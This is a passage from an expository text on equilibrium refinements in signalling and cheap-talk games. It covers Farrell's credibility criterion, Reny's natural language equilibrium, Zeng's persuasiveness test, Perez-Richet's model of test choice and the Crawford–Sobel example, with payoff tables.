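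In one of their examples, a firm knows its own quality and decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses how hard to work. The worker wants to match effort to the firm's quality. A firm that does not hire gets a payoff of 0.

| Firm's quality | Worker's effort high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires because workers would assume that any firm that hired was of low quality, and would make little effort. Farrell's criterion does not rule this out. If workers believed the claim "we are of high or medium quality" and worked accordingly, low-quality firms would gain too, so they would mimic it. But low quality is not a justified type. For any mixture of efforts, the payoffs of the high- and medium-quality firms add up to at least six times the low-quality firm's. Whenever a low-quality firm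 would be willing to hire, one of the other two strictly wants to, so the equilibrium fails.

The learning model explains why mimicry by low-quality firms does not preserve the no-hiring outcome. Firms play many more rounds than workers do, so most firms that hire know what to expect. If a population had settled on not hiring, the few workers who were hired would almost never meet an experienced low-quality firm. They would not learn to distrust the claim, so it would work, and the population could not have settled. This is a proof by contradiction, like Baliga and Sjöström's defence of durability. It shows that not hiring cannot last, but not that the claim will stay true, since low-quality firms also hire once workers respond well.

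Philip Reny instead ties credibility to deception. In his first paper on natural language equilibrium, the sender can make statements about the strategy he is using, and the receiver believes an unexpected statement unless she can see it as a rational attempt to deceive. In almost all signalling games, only strategically stable outcomes survive this convention. The sequel, *Natural Language Equilibrium II*, strengthens the convention by requiring the receiver to believe any statement unless believing it would make it profitable to use the statement deceptively. With this addition, the approach also refines equilibria in games of pure communication.

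The stronger convention is close to Farrell's second condition, and it raises the same question of whether to measure a liar's profit against the old or the new payoff from silence.

### Who leaves first, and who follows

Zeng takes over the comparison between equilibria from Mailath and colleagues, but no longer requires every sender of the new message to want the change from the outset. To compare a tested equilibrium with a challenger, his test proceeds as follows:

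1. Choose a message that some types send in the challenger. At least one of them must do strictly better there than in the tested equilibrium.
2. Divide the senders of this message into those that do at least as well in the challenger and those that strictly prefer the tested equilibrium.
3. Let the willing group leave. The receiver stops attributing the old messages to it and replies to whoever may still be sending them.
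4. If this new reply leaves an unwilling type no better off than it would be in the challenger, that type leaves too. Adjust the reply again and go on to the next type, in any order that works.

Zeng says that the message triggers an unraveling if every unwilling type eventually leaves. The challenger is then more persuasive than the tested equilibrium. An equilibrium is most persuasive if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the sender different payoffs.

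His main example extends the education model to three productivity levels, 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 35%, 20% and 45%. A unit of education costs a worker 1 divided by his productivity. Three of the equilibria are enough to show how the test works.

| Equilibrium | Education (low, medium, high) | Payoffs (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 0, 0, 0 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| Each type separates | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
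| Medium and high study together | 0, 1.69, 1.69 | 1, 1.85, 2.13 |

(Zeng prints 1.1 for the shared level of education, but only 1.69 fits his payoffs and keeps low-productivity workers from joining.)

The third equilibrium is more persuasive than the second because both groups that study together do better. Compared with the first, high-productivity workers gain slightly and medium-productivity workers lose. But if the high-productivity workers leave, the firm pays workers without education only 1.36, the average of those who remain. A medium-productivity worker gets 1.85 by studying, so he studies too. Low-productivity workers never send the message in question, so their loss does not matter to the test.

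The challenge does not work in reverse. Low and medium workers would prefer to return to the equilibrium in which nobody studies. But if the medium workers did so, the firm would assume that anyone with 1.69 units of education was a high-productivity worker and pay 3. That worker would get 2.44 and so would stay. The undefeated equilibrium criterion does not select between these two outcomes, because medium-productivity workers prefer one and high-productivity workers prefer the other.

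Zeng proves that in education games of this general kind, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one best for the highest type, with ties settled by what is best for the next type down. A learning model of the two-type case by Nöldeke and Samuelson (1997), from outside the refinement literature, gives this result some support. In their model, the outcome best for the high type always belongs to the set of outcomes that recur, while the one the intuitive criterion selects may not.

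The message in the first step need not be new. Suppose education is either 0 or 1, and workers of productivity 2/3 and 1 are equally common. Education costs the less productive workers 1/2 and the more productive 1/4. If nobody studies, everyone gets 5/6. In the separating equilibrium, the less productive workers get 2/3 and the more productive get 3/4, so both types would prefer that nobody studied. Neither can signal this with an unexpected act, because some workers choose zero education in every equilibrium. Undefeated equilibrium therefore rejects nothing here. Zeng's test rejects the separating equilibrium, since the firm can see that the more productive workers would also prefer to choose zero. In cheap-talk games, persuasiveness therefore works without Farrell's assumption that some messages remain unused.

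The results for Farrell's games follow from the payoffs the two types get in each equilibrium.

| Game | t1 and t2 under babbling | t1 and t2 under full revelation | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will tell you" | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Revelation |
| "I won't tell you" | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Babbling |
| "I can't tell you" | 0, 2 | Not an equilibrium | Babbling |
| Variant in which t2 gets −1 from passing for t1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | Revelation |

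In the first two games the types agree, so no type needs convincing. In the variant they disagree, and it matters which equilibrium challenges the other. Only t1 sends "my type is t1" in the revealing equilibrium, and t1 gains, so revelation is more persuasive than babbling. For babbling to challenge revelation, t2 would have to leave first and t1 would have to follow. But t1 stays, because it still gets 2 from identifying itself whatever t2 does.

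In "I can't tell you", t2 would copy t1's claim for the reason step 4 describes, but the test ends before that step because no other equilibrium contains the claim.

### A model in which two kinds of test agree

The two approaches need not conflict. In Perez-Richet's model, a sender of high or low quality wants a receiver's approval, and the receiver wants to approve only high quality. The sender learns her type and then chooses one of the available tests, and the receiver sees both her choice and the result. She cannot simply state her type. If no test reveals quality perfectly, any available test can be the one that both types choose in equilibrium, as long as the receiver takes every other choice as a sign of low quality.

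Suppose the sender is high quality with probability 40%, wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly rejecting, and there are two tests.

| | High quality passes | Low quality passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 80% | 50% |
| Test B | 90% | 30% |

If both types take the same test, the receiver approves exactly those who pass. A high-quality sender prefers test B, and a low-quality sender prefers test A. In one equilibrium, both take test A.

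In Perez-Richet's version of undefeated equilibrium, choosing B means proposing the equilibrium in which both types choose B. Only the high type prefers that equilibrium, so the receiver should conclude that the sender is high quality and approve regardless of the result. Both types would then switch to B, so the original equilibrium fails.

The neologism-based version lets the sender choose B and add "I am of high quality". If the receiver believes this, she always approves, so both types would say it. She therefore returns to her prior and approves only those who pass B. Now only the high type gains, which leads back to the belief that the sender is of high quality, and the cycle repeats. Perez-Richet allows the receiver any belief between those that the cycle produces, here from 40% to certainty. Under any of these beliefs, a high-quality sender gets approval at least 90% of the time,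 so the equilibrium with test A fails again. The equilibrium with test B survives both criteria, because a sender who chose A instead could not rule out the belief that she is of low quality. Perez-Richet proves in general that the two criteria, together with a third adapted from mechanism design, select exactly the equilibria that are best for the high type.

The agreement depends on relaxing both original definitions. Under Farrell's definition, no statement accompanying test B is credible, because there is no set of types whose members are exactly those who would gain if the statement were believed. The equilibrium with test A would therefore survive. It would also survive under the 1993 definition of undefeated equilibrium, because the low type takes test B in the challenging equilibrium but prefers the equilibrium with test A.

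Following the chain of speakers doesn't solve Farrell's problem either, because every link compares payoffs with those of the tested equilibrium. In "I can't tell you", the claim to be t1 attracts only t1 at the first link and at every later one, because t2's payoff from staying silent is always taken to be 2. The chain version would therefore reject babbling, just as Farrell's criterion does. Using the equilibrium payoffs does no harm in the persuasion model, because a low type left alone with test A would get no approval, which gives it one more reason to follow the high type to B.

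### Lone equilibria, cycles and finer intervals

Automatically accepting a game's only equilibrium outcome has a drawback. Suppose t2's payoff from passing for t1 in "I can't tell you" is 0.01 instead of 1, so that t2 gains almost nothing by lying. Revelation is still not an equilibrium, and both undefeated equilibrium and persuasiveness accept babbling, where t1 loses its entire payoff of 2. People who lie only when it is worth the trouble might well tell the truth here.

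When there are several equilibria, comparisons between them can be circular. In Kreps's coordination game, each type wants to use the same signal to identify itself. The game has two revealing equilibria, and each is more persuasive than the other. Zeng takes a harder case from Mailath and colleagues and calls it the reasonable doubt game. It has three equally likely types, each of which can opt out for a payoff of 2 or send a message that the receiver answers.

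| Equilibrium | t1 | t2 | t3 | Types that share a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | t1 and t3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | t1 and t2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | t2 and t3 |
| Everyone opts out | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

No equilibrium of this game is undefeated. Types t1 and t3 do better in equilibrium 1 than in equilibrium 2, so 1 is more persuasive than 2. Likewise, 2 is more persuasive than 3, and 3 is more persuasive than 1. A receiver who hears the message of equilibrium 1 may therefore suspect that t3, who prefers equilibrium 3, would have sent a different message. If she concludes that she faces only t1, her reply gives t1 −2 instead of 5.

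Zeng suggests that the players will opt out, because that equilibrium is free of such doubts. But like the pooling equilibrium he favours in the coordination game, it is the *least* persuasive, since every other equilibrium challenges it successfully. The advice is sensible for strangers who play once, and Rabin gave it for his circle of four types, but the definition favours the other equilibria, and Zeng leaves open how far the advice generalises. Recurrence gives a different answer, because players who move from each equilibrium to a more persuasive one go from 2 to 1 to 3 and back to 2, and never return to opting out.

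Existence is also a problem in recent work on disclosure. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) reject an equilibrium if a group of types can profit from an announced deviation that only its members are able and willing to join. This test can reject every equilibrium, so they need restrictions on preferences and evidence to guarantee that one survives.

Zeng reports that persuasiveness cannot uniquely select the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford–Sobel model. Applying his definition to the uniform-quadratic example shows that whether it does so depends on the bias. At a bias of 1/20, where at most three intervals fit, the test does select the three-action equilibrium. In that equilibrium, types between 2/15 and 7/15 send the middle message, and the receiver replies with 0.3. Types between 0.2 and 0.45 prefer this reply to the one they get in the two-action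 equilibrium. When they switch to the middle message, the reply to the old low message falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the reply to the old high message rises from 0.7 to 0.725. Types just outside the range then switch too, and the range keeps widening until it runs from 2/15 to 7/15. Babbling fails more simply, since every type below 2/15 prefers the lowest of the three replies to the babbling reply of 0.5.

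At a bias of 0.03 a four-action equilibrium also exists, but the unraveling does not reach it. Its second message comes from types between 0.07 and 0.26, and the receiver answers with 0.165. Type 0.26 wants 0.29. If it keeps its message from the three-action equilibrium while the types below it leave, the reply rises to at most 0.403, which is still closer to 0.29 than 0.165 is. Type 0.26 therefore keeps its old message, so the new one does not attract all its senders. The other three messages fail in the same way. The three-action equilibrium cannot challenge the four-action one either, so no equilibrium is most persuasive, although the no-incentive-to-separate condition still selects the four-action one.
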